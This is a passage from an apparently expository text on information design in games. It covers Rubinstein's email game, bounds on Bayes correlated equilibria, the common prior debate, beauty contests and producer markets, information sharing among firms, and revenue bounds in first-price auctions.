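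If the software stops after n emails, the same induction applies to any player still waiting for a reply. Both players can play B only if all n emails arrive, which has probability 0.99ⁿ in state b. With ten emails, the probability that the state is b and both players play B is 0.4 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.36. With a hundred it is 0.15, and with five hundred it is below 0.003. Each extra confirmation gives a player more information about what the other knows, but also a reason to back out if it doesn't arrive.

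According to *Faulty Communication*, coordination still fails when the messages have more realistic timing, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. But in *Coordination in an Email Game Without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players on equal terms, and they can then coordinate on B if messages fail rarely enough. With the payoffs here, if the mediator sends each player one email and the network loses each independently, the failure rate can be at most one in three.

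### The outcomes that remain possible without a protocol

An analyst who knows only the payoffs and the odds can't tell how many emails the software sends or whether Carol and Dan also talk on the phone. The Bayes correlated equilibria cover all these cases. We write b(BA) for the probability that the state is b, Carol plays B and Dan plays A, and use the same notation for the other seven combinations. The four probabilities for state b add up to 0.4, and the four for state a add up to 0.6.

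When Carol plays B, she must not gain on average by switching to A. In state b, switching would cost her 1 if Dan plays B and save her 2 if he plays A. In state a, it would make no difference if Dan plays B and would gain her 3 if he plays A, since she would get 1 instead of −2. Her obedience condition for B, and Dan's, are therefore

b(BB) ≥ 2b(BA) + 3a(BA),

b(BB) ≥ 2b(AB) + 3a(AB).

Carol and Dan must also be willing to play A whenever they play it. For Carol this requires 3a(AA) + 2b(AA) ≥ b(AB), and Dan's condition is the same with b(BA) in place of b(AB).

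These conditions do not restrict how often the players coordinate on B in state b. All four hold if both players always play A, which makes the probability that the state is b and both play B equal to 0. They also hold if both players learn the state and match it, which makes this probability 0.4. Mixtures of the two give every value in between.

The analyst cannot even rule out that the players never match the state. Suppose both know the state and play B in state a and A in state b. Neither gains by switching alone, although both are always wrong. This outcome depends on the tie in state a. But if both playing B in that state lowered each player's payoff by a small amount δ, the lowest possible probability of matching the state would rise only from zero to 0.6δ.

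The conditions do limit how often someone plays B alone. Let x be the probability that exactly one player plays B in state b, and y the same for state a. Adding the two conditions for B gives

2b(BB) ≥ 2x + 3y.

State b has probability 0.4, which includes both b(BB) and x, so b(BB) is at most 0.4 − x. Substituting this gives 0.8 ≥ 4x + 3y, and 4x + 3y is at least 3(x + y). Therefore x + y, the total probability that exactly one player plays B, is at most 4/15, or about 0.27. With general payoffs, the same steps give an upper bound of 2pM/(L + M).

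The bound can be reached if each player has a private alarm that always sounds in state b. In state a, Carol's alarm alone sounds with probability 2/9, Dan's alone sounds with probability 2/9, and otherwise neither sounds. Suppose each player plays B after hearing an alarm and A otherwise. A player who hears an alarm assigns probability 3/4 to state b, in which case the other player hears one too. The expected payoff from B is therefore 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4. Playing A would yield 1 in the remaining quarter of cases, so its expected payoff is also 1/4, and the player is indifferent and willing to play B. A player who hears nothing knows that the state is a and strictly prefers A. Both players play B whenever the state is b, and exactly one plays B in 4/9 of the cases in which the state is a, so the overall probability that one player plays B alone is 0.6 × 4/9 = 4/15.

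The table shows where this outcome and the earlier ones lie.

| What the players observe | Both play B in state b | Exactly one plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with endless confirmations (Rubinstein's equilibrium) | 0 | 0 |
| One email without confirmation | 0.396 | 0.004 |
| The state, by public announcement (both match it) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Private alarms that are sometimes false | 0.4 | 0.267 |

If we plot the two probabilities against each other, the set of all BCE is a four-sided region. Rubinstein's equilibrium is the corner at (0, 0) and the full-information equilibrium is the corner at (0.4, 0). The alarms give the corner at (0.4, 4/15). The fourth corner is at (0.2, 0.2). There, both players always play A in state a. In state b, they both play B half the time, and only one of them plays B the other half.

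The region also gives a robust prediction that a player is left alone with B no more often than the two players succeed with it, because 2b(BB) is at least 2x + 3y and therefore at least 2(x + y). If an analyst saw 30 per cent of plays end with a lone B and only 10 per cent with both players choosing B in state b, no information structure could produce these frequencies.

Suppose the analyst knows that both players learn the state, but not what else they learn. The highest probability that one player plays B alone then falls from 4/15 to 8/45, or about 0.18. It falls because nobody would play B alone in state a, and a player who plays A in state b must find that worthwhile even knowing that the state is b. The probability that both players play B in state b can still be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

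### When the players have different priors

The derivation of 4/15 added Carol's condition to Dan's. This works only if both conditions contain the same probabilities, as they do under a common prior.

Suppose instead that Carol is certain that the state is b, that Dan is certain of it too, and that he will play B. Dan is certain that the state is a, that Carol is certain of it too, and that she will play A. Carol therefore plays B and Dan plays A, and each choice is optimal given the player's beliefs. This pair of beliefs can arise if the players have no common prior. Under a common prior it would have probability zero, because Carol would have to allow for the possibility that Dan believes what he does. An observer who watched many such pairs of players would see exactly one player in each pair choose B.

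The bound also fails for the probabilities that the players themselves expect, not just for actual frequencies. Suppose Carol knows only the odds and thinks that Dan will play B with probability 0.85 in either state. She expects 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 from A and 0.4 × 0.85 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.04 from B, so she plays A. Dan thinks the same about her and also plays A. Each therefore expects, with probability 0.85, that the other will be the only one to play B. Carol can still think that Dan is rational, because she may believe that he often gets a signal that convinces him that the state is b and that she will play B. Dan only has to regard such a signal as possible, however unlikely. A player can expect a lone B in this way with probability at most 13/15, the limit implied by that player's own obedience conditions.

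Bergemann and Morris (2017), in *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness*, describe what an analyst can still predict in such cases. They start with every action available to each type of each player and delete actions in rounds. In each round, a type loses every action that is not optimal under any permitted conjecture about the state and the other players' types and actions. A conjecture is permitted if it gives weight only to states and types the player considers possible and to actions that have survived earlier rounds. The actions that remain at the end are belief-free rationalizable. They depend on which states and types each player considers possible, but not on the probabilities he assigns to them.

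In the email game with no initial signals, the deletion removes neither action. Action A is optimal for a player who is certain that the state is a and that the other will play A, and the same is true of B with state b. Both actions therefore survive the first round, so the same conjectures remain available in the second round and in every later one.

Bergemann and Morris prove that a type's belief-free rationalizable actions are exactly those it might play in a Bayes Nash equilibrium after receiving further signals, if each player may have his own view of how the signals arise. To show that each of these actions can be played, they give the player a rare signal for each surviving action, after which he holds a conjecture that makes the action optimal. To show that no other action can be played, they prove by induction that no action deleted in any round can be optimal in equilibrium. They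 must assume that no player expects another to receive a signal that the other considers impossible for himself, because Bayes' rule would not determine what the other player believes after receiving it. Aumann pointed out the need for such a restriction in his 1974 article.

The result extends a 1987 result by Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel for games in which the payoffs are certain. They showed that if players may have different priors about signals unrelated to payoffs, the actions they can play in equilibrium are exactly the rationalizable ones. In Chicken, both drivers may dare because each is certain that the other will yield, so the limit of one collision in five no longer applies either.

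Bergemann and Morris arrange four solution concepts according to whether the players share a prior and what their extra signals can tell them:

| | Extra signals may be informative about the state or others' signals | Extra signals only help players coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| **Common prior** | Bayes correlated equilibrium | Belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium |
| **Possibly different priors** | Belief-free rationalizability | Interim correlated rationalizability |

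In a belief-invariant BCE, a player learns nothing new about the state or the other players' signals from his recommendation, though it may be correlated with their recommendations. Interim correlated rationalizability deletes actions in the same rounds as the belief-free version, but a player's conjecture must keep the exact probabilities he already assigns to states and types.

If we add a tiny penalty for joint play of B in state a to Carol and Dan's game with endless emails, they must always play A under both concepts in the right-hand column, because the induction used only each player's beliefs about the state and the other's count of emails. Under both concepts in the left-hand column, they may coordinate on B, because they might also have had a phone call. So in this game the prediction about joint play of B depends on whether the players might have learned more, and not on whether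 they share a prior.

The opposite is true of a bet. Suppose two people can each accept or reject a bet in which one wins what the other loses, and anyone who accepts pays a small fee even if the other refuses. Under a common prior nobody accepts, because each could get 0 by refusing and so must expect at least 0, but the two payoffs add up to less than 0 whenever someone accepts. Without a common prior, both may accept because each is convinced he will win, whether or not their extra signals are informative. Bergemann and Morris say that their version needs no zero-sum assumption, but some limit of this kind on the payoffs is necessary. If the winner gained 10 and the loser lost only 1, two people who knew only that the odds were even would both accept.

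### Whether to assume a common prior

So the 4/15 bound is only as convincing as the argument for a common prior. Aumann thinks only differences in information can justify different probabilities, and he counts experience as information.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that tastes differ between people but resist the idea that probabilities do. Most of them rely on Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which derives both a utility function and a probability distribution separately for each person. Savage's axioms no more require Carol and Dan to start from the same probabilities than to enjoy the same food.

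The assumption also implies something that looks wrong in everyday life. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people share a prior and have common knowledge of the probabilities they now give to some event A, those probabilities must be equal. Liang gives the short proof, which starts from the smallest event that is common knowledge between them. The first person gives A probability q₁ after every signal he could have received within that event, so his average over those signals is also q₁. The second person's average is q₂ for the same reason. Both averages equal the prior probability of A given the common-knowledge event, so q₁ = q₂.

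Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to make two people agree. In one of Liang's examples, one person gives an event probability 1/2 and the other gives it 1/3. Each knows the other's figure, but the second does not know that the first knows his. Still, people who have talked at length and understand each other's views perfectly well also go on disagreeing. A defender can reply that they are not fully rational or do not quite believe each other, but both replies also cast doubt on other parts of the model.

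In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul makes a deeper objection, which is to Aumann's claim that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view of the world. Gul considers two interpretations of the model and argues that neither supports the claim. In the first, the model only describes the players' present beliefs, so the prior belongs to a stage that never took place. This also troubled Weinstein and Yildiz, and Gul concludes that it leaves both the common prior assumption and Aumann's result without an interpretation. In the second, the prior stage is real, but Gul regards this interpretation as distinctively non-Bayesian, partly because it requires players to have probabilities for their own actions. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, explains that this departs from Savage because Savage's states of the world leave out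 the decision maker's own choice, while Aumann's include it. He concludes that Aumann's defence of the common prior is purely formal. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* adds that even a good reason to assume that the players have common knowledge of the model is not a reason to assume that they have a prior over its states.

The first half of this objection has a fairly good answer. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, restate the assumption in terms of the players' current beliefs, without any earlier stage. Several other economists found similar conditions at about the same time. In a model with finitely many states, the players' beliefs are consistent with a common prior if and only if there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that every player expects to gain. This gives the assumption a meaning,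 but it does not show that real people satisfy it.

Asking the players about their beliefs would not settle the matter either. Lipman (2003) shows that, for any finite number of levels of beliefs about beliefs, a common prior imposes almost no restriction, as long as it is common knowledge that the players never rule out what is actually true. The certain Carol and the certain Dan fail this condition, since each is sure of something false about the other. If each had a little doubt, some common prior would reproduce their beliefs to as many levels as anyone could ask about. This is compatible with the 4/15 bound, which limits how often something happens over many plays, so a single play cannot contradict it.

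Hanson (2006) defends common priors by arguing that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. If Carol thinks that chance or upbringing gave her and Dan different priors, and that this has nothing to do with which state is more likely, she has no good reason to prefer her own. To keep a different prior, she has to think that hers came about in a better way than his. Many people do think this about themselves, so the argument is better as advice about what Carol should believe than as a description of what she does believe.

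Aumann's practical argument is that the theory excludes very little without a common prior. Hellman reports a stronger claim, that "anything is possible" in that case. The stronger claim is false in general, though it is nearly true in the email game, where both actions survive for both players. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* discusses Morris's case against it. In the game from the first section, Ann stays out when she learns that θ is −0.4, whatever her prior. Bergemann and Morris show that play is also restricted, though weakly, in a class of similar coordination games. A player may take the risky action only if he thinks the good state possible, thinks it possible that the state is good and the other player thinks the good state possible, and so on without end.

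Aumann, who defends the common prior, admits that it does not follow from Bayesian rationality, so a critic can reject it without calling anyone irrational. Bergemann and Morris, who are willing to do without it, acknowledge a tension in dropping it while still assuming equilibrium, where players are right about each other's strategies. They cite an argument by Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine that any natural process by which players learn to play an equilibrium would also teach them a common prior. If Carol and Dan have used the same alarms hundreds of times, they have probably learned how often the alarms are false, and the 4/15 bound is credible. The bound is much harder to defend if they are strangers who will play once, and so is the assumption that Carol knows what Dan does when his alarm sounds.

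## Many players who respond to an average: beauty contests and competing producers

Carol and Dan each had two actions and faced one other player. In many markets, people choose a quantity, a price or a forecast, and they care about the average choice of everyone else. Bergemann and Morris analyse such games in their 2013 article. A few formulas describe all the symmetric, normally distributed Bayes correlated equilibria of their model, so it is easy to see which features of behaviour depend on the players' information.

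The model has a continuum of players, which means that there are so many that no single player affects the average action A. Each player i chooses a number aᵢ, and his best choice is

aᵢ = r Eᵢ[A] + s Eᵢ[θ] + k,

where Eᵢ is his expectation given what he knows. The payoff state θ is the same for everyone and has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_θ. The numbers r, s and k come from the payoffs. The size of s measures how strongly a player wants to respond to the state, and r measures how he wants to respond to the others. If r is positive, he wants to do more when they do more, and economists call the actions strategic complements. If r is negative, he wants to do less when they do more, and the actions are strategic substitutes.

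Bergemann and Morris assume that r is below 1, so when the average rises, a player raises his own action by less. If everyone knows θ, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose (k + sθ)/(1 − r). This is also the only correlated equilibrium, so, unlike in Chicken, a mediator cannot change anything once the players know the payoffs.

One example is the beauty contest of Morris and Hyun Song Shin, named after Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick. The players can be thought of as forecasters who want to be right but also close to the average forecast. A player who forecasts a when the truth is θ and the average forecast is A loses (1 − r)(a − θ)² + r(a − A)², so the best forecast is (1 − r)E[θ] + rE[A]. This is the general formula with s = 1 − r and k = 0. The numbers below are for r = s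 = 0.5, which gives accuracy and conformity equal weight.

The other example is a market with many small producers. Making a quantity a costs a²/2, and the market price is sθ + rA + k, where θ is the strength of demand. The coefficient r is negative because higher average output lowers the price. One more unit costs a producer about a, so he expands until his output equals the price he expects, which again gives the general formula. Here r = −2 and s = 1. In both examples σ_θ is 1.

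### What every equilibrium has in common

Taking the average of both sides of the best-response formula, over players and over everything they might observe, gives E[A] = rE[A] + sμ + k. Therefore

E[A] = (k + sμ)/(1 − r)

in every BCE. The forecasters are right on average and the producers make (k + μ)/3 on average, whatever they know. Better information changes when a producer makes more or less, but not how much he makes in the long run.

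The spread of actions depends on information, and obedience determines how. Suppose a player hears only his recommended action, and it is one unit higher than usual. Obeying is optimal only if this news raises rE[A] + sE[θ] by exactly one unit. Let ρ_aa′ be the correlation between two players' actions, ρ_aθ the correlation between a player's action and the state, and σ_a the standard deviation of a player's action. With normal distributions, a recommendation one unit higher raises the expected average by ρ_aa′ and the expected state by ρ_aθσ_θ/σ_a. So

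rρ_aa′ + sρ_aθσ_θ/σ_a = 1, or σ_a = sρ_aθσ_θ/(1 − rρ_aa′).

A standard deviation cannot be negative, so ρ_aθ must be zero or have the same sign as s. The only other restriction is ρ_aθ² ≤ ρ_aa′. It holds because the players' individual errors cancel out in the average, so a player's action can be related to the state only through A. The correlation between A and θ is ρ_aθ/√ρ_aa′, and no correlation can exceed 1 in absolute value. If every player's action is strongly correlated with the state, the players' actions must therefore also be strongly correlated with each other.

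Bergemann and Morris prove that these conditions are also sufficient. Any symmetric normal distribution is a BCE if it has the required mean and standard deviation and its correlations satisfy the two restrictions. If the distributions are not normal, the formulas for the mean and standard deviation still hold, but they no longer describe the outcome completely.

One robust prediction is that players never react to something unrelated to the state. If ρ_aθ is zero, the formula makes σ_a zero too, so everyone always takes the same action. A rumour with no bearing on θ cannot change the forecasts, because each forecaster matches only half of any move he expects from the others, and so the reaction shrinks to zero. This depends on r being below 1. In Carol and Dan's game, by contrast, pure coordination signals could change what they did.

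The correlations are almost unrestricted, and neither restriction on them involves r. This will be a problem for anyone estimating r from data.

### Which information leads to which outcome

Every permitted pair of correlations can arise when each player sees a private signal, equal to θ plus an error of his own, and a public signal, equal to θ plus an error that everyone shares. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so in these examples a signal with precision 1 is as informative as the prior. Bergemann and Morris show that as long as actions vary at all, exactly one pair of precisions produces each permitted pair of correlations.

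| What the players observe | ρ_aa′ | ρ_aθ | σ_a for forecasters | σ_a for producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| A private signal with precision 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.354 |
| A public signal with precision 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.236 |
| The state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 |

The forecasters' actions vary most when they know the state θ. Each forecaster responds to θ and to the others' actions, so the actions vary more when they are more correlated with θ or with each other.

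For the producers, a higher ρ_aθ increases the spread but a higher ρ_aa′ reduces it. When all producers know that demand is strong, they all expand, which holds down the price each is responding to. ρ_aθ² cannot exceed ρ_aa′. If it is as high as possible, the variance of a producer's output is ρ_aa′/(1 + 2ρ_aa′)². This rises from 0 to a peak of 0.125 at ρ_aa′ = 0.5, then falls to 0.111 at full information, where ρ_aa′ = 1. In general, the peak is at ρ_aa′ = −1/r if r is below −1, and at full information otherwise.

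So an analyst who knows only the payoffs can say that the standard deviation is between 0 and 1 for forecasts and between 0 and 0.354 for output.

### When the analyst knows some of the signals

Known initial signals narrow these ranges, as they did for the single investor. If each player has a private signal with precision 1 and may know more, ρ_aθ² must be at least 0.5 in both examples. The standard deviation of forecasts then lies between 0.47 and 1, which is still a wide range. The standard deviation of producers' output lies between 0.326 and 0.354, which is almost a point prediction. Further information would let a producer respond more closely to demand but would also let his rivals do the same, and the two effects nearly offset each other.

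Knowing that the players share a public signal with precision 1 puts a high minimum on the correlation between their actions, about 0.91 for forecasters and 0.62 for producers. Forecasters rely on a public signal more than its accuracy would justify, because it also helps them predict the others' forecasts. If the private and public signals are equally precise, a player weights the public signal 1/(1 − r) times as heavily as the private one. This ratio is 2 for a forecaster and 1/3 for a producer, who would rather not expand when everybody else does.

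Bergemann and Morris prove that this pattern is general. As r increases, a known private signal restricts the possible correlations less and a known public signal restricts them more. For a given ρ_aa′, a known public signal rules out very high values of ρ_aθ as well as very low ones, because some of the correlation between players' actions must come from their response to the error in the public signal.

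### Whether firms should share what they know

Firms in an industry sometimes give their sales figures or forecasts to a trade association, which reports back to them. Since the early 1980s, economists have asked whether firms would agree to share this information before seeing their own figures. Bergemann and Morris report that Clarke (1983) found that firms never want to share when they choose quantities under uncertainty about a common demand parameter. With linear demand and constant marginal cost, the result held for any number of firms and any precision of their signals.

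An example with two firms shows why. Suppose they produce at no cost and the price is a constant plus θ minus their total output. Then r is −0.5, s is 0.5, and a firm's expected profit is the average of its squared output. If each firm has a private signal with precision 1, the signals add 0.080 to a firm's expected profit, compared with knowing nothing. If the firms pool their signals, they add only 0.074. Pooling gives each firm a better estimate of demand, but its rival then raises output at the same times it does.

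Later work by Kirby and by Raith found that sharing everything can be best if marginal costs rise steeply enough, because a firm with such costs gains more from knowing demand. In these models, the best policy was either to share everything or to share nothing, but these models assumed that the association gives every firm the same report. Bergemann and Morris drop this assumption. They look for the BCE that is best for the firms, then work out which information structure leads to it.

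In the market with many producers, a producer's output equals the price he expects, so his expected profit is half his squared output. His average output is the same in every BCE. Producers therefore do best under the information that makes individual output vary most, which for r = −2 means ρ_aa′ = ρ_aθ² = 0.5. These correlations arise only if each producer estimates demand with an error of his own. Public information cannot produce them, because it makes the producers' outputs too similar.

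The association can provide such estimates because, with very many firms, the average of their signals reveals θ. It then adds a separate random error for each firm and sends each firm its own figure. The table shows how much a firm's expected profit rises because of information under three policies, for different levels of precision of the firms' own signals.

| Precision of each firm's own signal | No sharing | Full sharing | Best policy |
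|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0510 | 0.0556 | 0.0625 (separate noisy reports) |
| 0.5 | 0.0600 | 0.0556 | 0.0625 (separate noisy reports) |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0556 | 0.0625 (no sharing) |
| 4 | 0.0592 | 0.0556 | 0.0592 (no sharing) |

If the firms could only share everything or nothing, they would share everything when their own signals had precision 0.25 and nothing when the precision was 0.5. In both cases they would do better with separate noisy reports. A noisy report that went to everybody would not work as well. If the firms' own signals have precision 0.25, a public announcement with precision 1 leaves them with 0.0464, which is worse than no announcement.

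When the firms' own signals have precision 1 or more, their outputs are already at least as correlated as they would like, so they share nothing, as Clarke concluded. For r between −1 and 0, full sharing is best because a producer's price responds only weakly to total output. He therefore cares more about knowing demand than about producing a different amount from his rivals.

With few firms, opposite errors may be better than independent ones. In the duopoly above, suppose that the firms have no signals of their own and the association knows θ. The best symmetric policy is to tell one firm θ + e and the other θ − e, where e is a random error with the same variance as θ. Neither firm can then infer anything about the other's report from its own, so their outputs are uncorrelated. Each gains 0.125, compared with 0.111 if both knew θ. Bergemann and Morris point out that if r is more negative,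 the best information makes the firms' outputs negatively correlated, which is impossible for a continuum of players.

Firms probably could not keep such a scheme going. Any producer who compared reports with a few others would learn more about demand and increase his profit, and if all producers did this, their outputs would become as correlated as under full sharing. The result is more convincing as an upper bound on what firms could gain from any exchange of information.

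### Why similar actions do not reveal a wish to conform

So far the analyst has known r, s and k. An econometrician usually has the opposite problem of inferring people's payoffs from what they did. Suppose he sees the actions and the state in so many rounds that he knows all the means, standard deviations and correlations exactly. He still cannot tell whether r is positive or negative if he knows nothing about the players' information.

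The formulas from the start of the section show why. Take any r below 1 and set

s = σ_a(1 − rρ_aa′)/(ρ_aθσ_θ).

The standard deviation formula then holds. There is always a k that gives the right mean, and the restrictions on the correlations do not involve r. So every r below 1 fits the data perfectly for some choice of s, k and information structure.

For example, suppose that the data come from our forecasters, and that each of them has a private and a public signal with precision 1. The standard deviation of their forecasts is about 0.75, the correlation between two forecasts is 0.93 and the correlation of a forecast with the state is 0.80. All three rows of this table produce exactly these figures:

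| r | s | Precision of the private signal | Precision of the public signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| −2 | 2.67 | 0.05 | 1.92 |

In the top row, which is the true one, people make similar forecasts partly because they want their forecasts to be close. In the middle row, nobody cares what the others do, and the forecasts are similar because everybody relies on the same public signal. In the bottom row, people would prefer to differ from the average, but they have so little private information that they can hardly avoid following the public signal.

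The econometrician can still learn the sign of s, which is the same as the sign of ρ_aθ, so he knows that forecasters raise their forecasts when they expect a higher θ. He also knows that they would respond to a fully known state by more than ρ_aaʹσ_a/(ρ_aθσ_θ), about 0.87 in this example. The true response is 1, and the data provide no upper limit.

A similar problem arises with a single decision maker. If he responds weakly to the state, he may not care much about it, or he may care a great deal but have poor information. Statisticians call this attenuation bias. It leaves the size of s uncertain but not its sign. With many players, uncertainty about their information can leave even the direction in which they want to respond to each other unknown.

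The result bears on a problem that Charles Manski described in 1993. He showed that when people in a group behave alike, it is generally impossible to separate the influence of their behaviour on each other from the effects of the group's characteristics or of circumstances that its members share. The influence can be measured if the other two effects are absent, but Manski showed this assuming complete information. Bergemann and Morris show that it remains true when players have incomplete information if the econometrician knows the precision of their signals, but not otherwise.

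If he knows both precisions, and both are positive and finite, he can recover r exactly by working out from the data how much weight the players give each signal and comparing these weights with the precisions. In the example, forecasters give the public signal twice as much weight as an equally precise private one, so 1/(1 − r) is 2 and r is 0.5. If the players had only private signals, he would have no second weight to compare and could not recover r, even if he knew the precision exactly.

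Knowing a minimum for the precision of the private or public signals can be enough to determine the sign of r. In the table, as r falls, the private precision that fits the data falls and the public precision rises. So r must be positive if the econometrician knows that the forecasters' private signals have a precision above 0.36, and negative if he knows that a public signal has a precision above 1.44. Bergemann and Morris prove that a high enough minimum for one of the two precisions determines the sign whenever r is not zero and the actions do not follow the state perfectly.

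However, a known public signal can only rule out high values of r, and a known private signal can only rule out low ones. To show that people want to conform, one therefore has to show that they had good private information and made little use of it. Showing that they all had access to good public news does not help. Private information and its use are much harder to document, since published statistics leave a record and private knowledge usually does not.

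Knowledge about payoffs can also help. If the econometrician were sure that the forecasters' losses had the beauty-contest form, he would know that s = 1 − r, which only the top row of the table satisfies. Whether this assumption is easier to justify than one about information depends on the case.

Bergemann and Morris also mention Áureo de Paula and Xun Tang's test for multiple equilibria. It relies on the idea that if players' private signals are independent, their actions can be correlated only when the players sometimes switch between equilibria. In the model here, equilibrium is unique under each of these information structures, yet actions are correlated whenever players share information that the econometrician does not see. The econometrician could easily mistake this correlation for a sign of several equilibria. A later section discusses how competing firms' information creates the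 same difficulty in field data.

### How volatile can the average be?

Macroeconomists care more about the average action A than about individual actions, because A may represent an economy's total output. The standard deviation of A is √ρ_aa′ times σ_a. If all players have the same θ, this standard deviation is largest when they know θ. Its maximum is |s|σ_θ/(1 − r), which is 1 for the forecasters and 1/3 for the producers.

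This changes if each player also has a shock of his own. Suppose player i's payoff depends on θ + νᵢ, where νᵢ is independent across players and has mean zero. For a firm, θ might be the general state of demand and νᵢ the popularity of its own product. In *Information and volatility*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2015) find that, across all information structures, the average varies most when the players' signals contain no noise but mix the two kinds of shock.

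An example with r = 0 and s = 1 shows the mechanism without strategic interaction. Let θ have variance 1 and νᵢ variance 3. A player who knows both shocks chooses θ + νᵢ. The individual shocks cancel out, so the average is θ and has variance 1. Suppose instead that each player sees only 3θ + νᵢ. When it is high, he cannot tell whether general demand is strong or his own product is popular. His best estimate of θ + νᵢ is half of what he sees, or 1.5θ + 0.5νᵢ, so he responds too little to his own shock and too much to the common one. The average is then 1.5θ, with variance 2.25.

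No information structure can produce a higher variance than 2.25 in this case. The 2013 article gives the conditions for a BCE with individual shocks, which are ρ_aθ² ≤ ρ_aa′ and ρ_aν² ≤ 1 − ρ_aa′, where ρ_aν is the correlation between a player's action and his own shock. The standard deviation formula becomes σ_a = s(σ_θρ_aθ + σ_νρ_aν)/(1 − rρ_aa′). If s is positive, choosing the correlations that make the average vary most gives an upper bound on its standard deviation of

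s[σ_θ + √(σ_θ² + (1 − r)σ_ν²)]/(2(1 − r)).

With σ_ν = 0, this is the full-information level again. For our forecasters, individual shocks with variance 6 would raise it from 1 to 1.5. Bergemann and colleagues say the upper bound on volatility increases linearly in the variance of the individual shocks. In the formula here, the bound on the variance of A is close to linear when the individual shocks are large compared with the common one. It also stays well above zero as the common shock becomes very small, because the players' signals could give that shock a very large weight.

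The extreme signal is rather artificial, since it is hard to think of a source that would give general demand three times its proper weight. Robert Lucas had earlier based a theory of business cycles on a milder confusion of the same kind, in which producers see a price but do not know how much of it reflects general inflation. The result is very different if an analyst assumes that each player knows his own total θ + νᵢ but not how it divides. With r = 0, every player then chooses that total, and the variance of the average is exactly 1.

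Work on financial markets suggests that individual shocks can also have large effects on prices. *Macro-financial volatility under dispersed information* (Miao, Wu and Young, 2021) studies a model with production and share trading in which people have different information and depart slightly from fully rational expectations. The paper proves that the volatility of share prices grows without limit as the individual shocks become more volatile.

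But the bound depends on how people trade. In *Information, market power, and price volatility*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2021) analyse a market in which a finite number of traders each submit a schedule of how much they would buy at each price. These traders can let their purchases depend on the price, whereas the players above must choose before they know the average. Price volatility is then lower than the variance of the common shock, whatever the traders know. However, their market power can range from almost none to so much that no trade takes place, even when their information is arbitrarily close to complete.

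## Auctions and monopoly pricing: bounds on revenue and surplus

Unlike the traders at the end of the last section, bidders in a sealed-bid auction cannot let their purchases depend on the price, because each must bid before he knows what the others have offered. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what he bid. The seller may know roughly what such objects are usually worth, but she rarely knows what each bidder has learned about this one. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, work out how low the winning bids can be when only the distribution of values is known.

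### Three revenues for one oil tract

Suppose two companies bid for a tract worth the same amount v to either of them. Any v between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the average is 1/2. The seller sets no minimum price, so one of the companies always gets the tract, and the seller's revenue and the companies' profits add up to 1/2 on average.

If both companies know v, they bid each other up to v and the seller gets 1/2 on average. She also gets 1/2 if neither company knows anything, because both then bid 1/2.

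Now suppose that only one company knows v. In equilibrium it bids v/2, and its rival bids an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/2. The rival has to bid cautiously because it tends to win when the tract is poor. If it bids b, it wins only when v is below 2b, and the tract is then worth b on average, so it breaks even whatever it bids. If the informed company bids b, it wins with probability 2b, so its expected profit is 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. Expected revenue falls to 1/3, and the informed company earns 1/6 on average.

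The informed company strictly prefers its bid to any other. Bergemann and colleagues take this as a hint that another information structure might lower revenue further, since the incentive to bid more could still be weaker.

### A lower bound on winning bids

If winning bids were too low, one of the companies would gain by bidding more. To find out how low they can be before this happens, choose some level b and suppose that a company bids b whenever it would have bid less than b, and otherwise bids as before.

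Let W be the winning bid before the change. If W was above b, the change makes no difference, because either the company was already winning with a higher bid or b is not enough to win. If W was below b, the company now wins for certain and gets v − b. Before, it won half of these auctions and got v − W when it did. In equilibrium the change cannot be profitable, so

E[v − b | W < b] ≤ ½ E[v − W | W < b], or b ≥ ½ E[v | W < b] + ½ E[W | W < b].

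The factor ½ assumes that the companies win equally often. If they do not, adding their two conditions gives the same inequality.

This condition is easiest to satisfy if the low winning bids occur in auctions of poor tracts, because winning more of those auctions is then worth little. To find the lowest possible bids, we can therefore assume that the winning bid rises with v and write it as β(v). If b = β(w), the auctions with a winning bid below b are those in which v is below w, and v averages w/2 in them. The condition becomes

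β(w) ≥ w/4 + ½ × (the average of β(v) over all v below w).

Bids cannot be negative, so β(w) must be at least w/4. The average on the right is then at least w/8, so β(w) must be at least w/4 + w/16, or 0.3125w. Repeating the step gives 0.328w, and the coefficient keeps rising towards 1/3. The two sides are equal when β(w) = w/3.

The seller's average revenue is therefore at least 1/6, whatever the companies know. The argument also limits the whole distribution of winning bids. For example, at most 30 per cent of them can be below 0.1, and at most half can be below 1/6.

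Bergemann and colleagues also describe information that leads to exactly these bids. Each company receives an independent signal between 0 and 1, which is at most x with probability √x, and v equals the higher of the two signals. Each company bids a third of its signal, so the winning bid is v/3.

A company with a signal of 1/4 bids 1/12 and wins half the time. When it wins, the tract is worth 1/4, so its expected profit is ½(1/4 − 1/12) = 1/12. If it bid 1/3, it would always win, and the tract would be worth 5/12 on average, so its expected profit would again be 1/12. Every bid in between gives the same profit, because the gain from winning more valuable tracts is exactly offset by the higher price the company pays for every tract it wins. Bids below 1/12 give less.

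### When each bidder has his own value

In the textbook example, two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each bidder knows only his own value. Each bids half his value. The bidder with the higher value wins, so the average surplus is 2/3. On average, the seller gets 1/3 and the two bidders together get 1/3.

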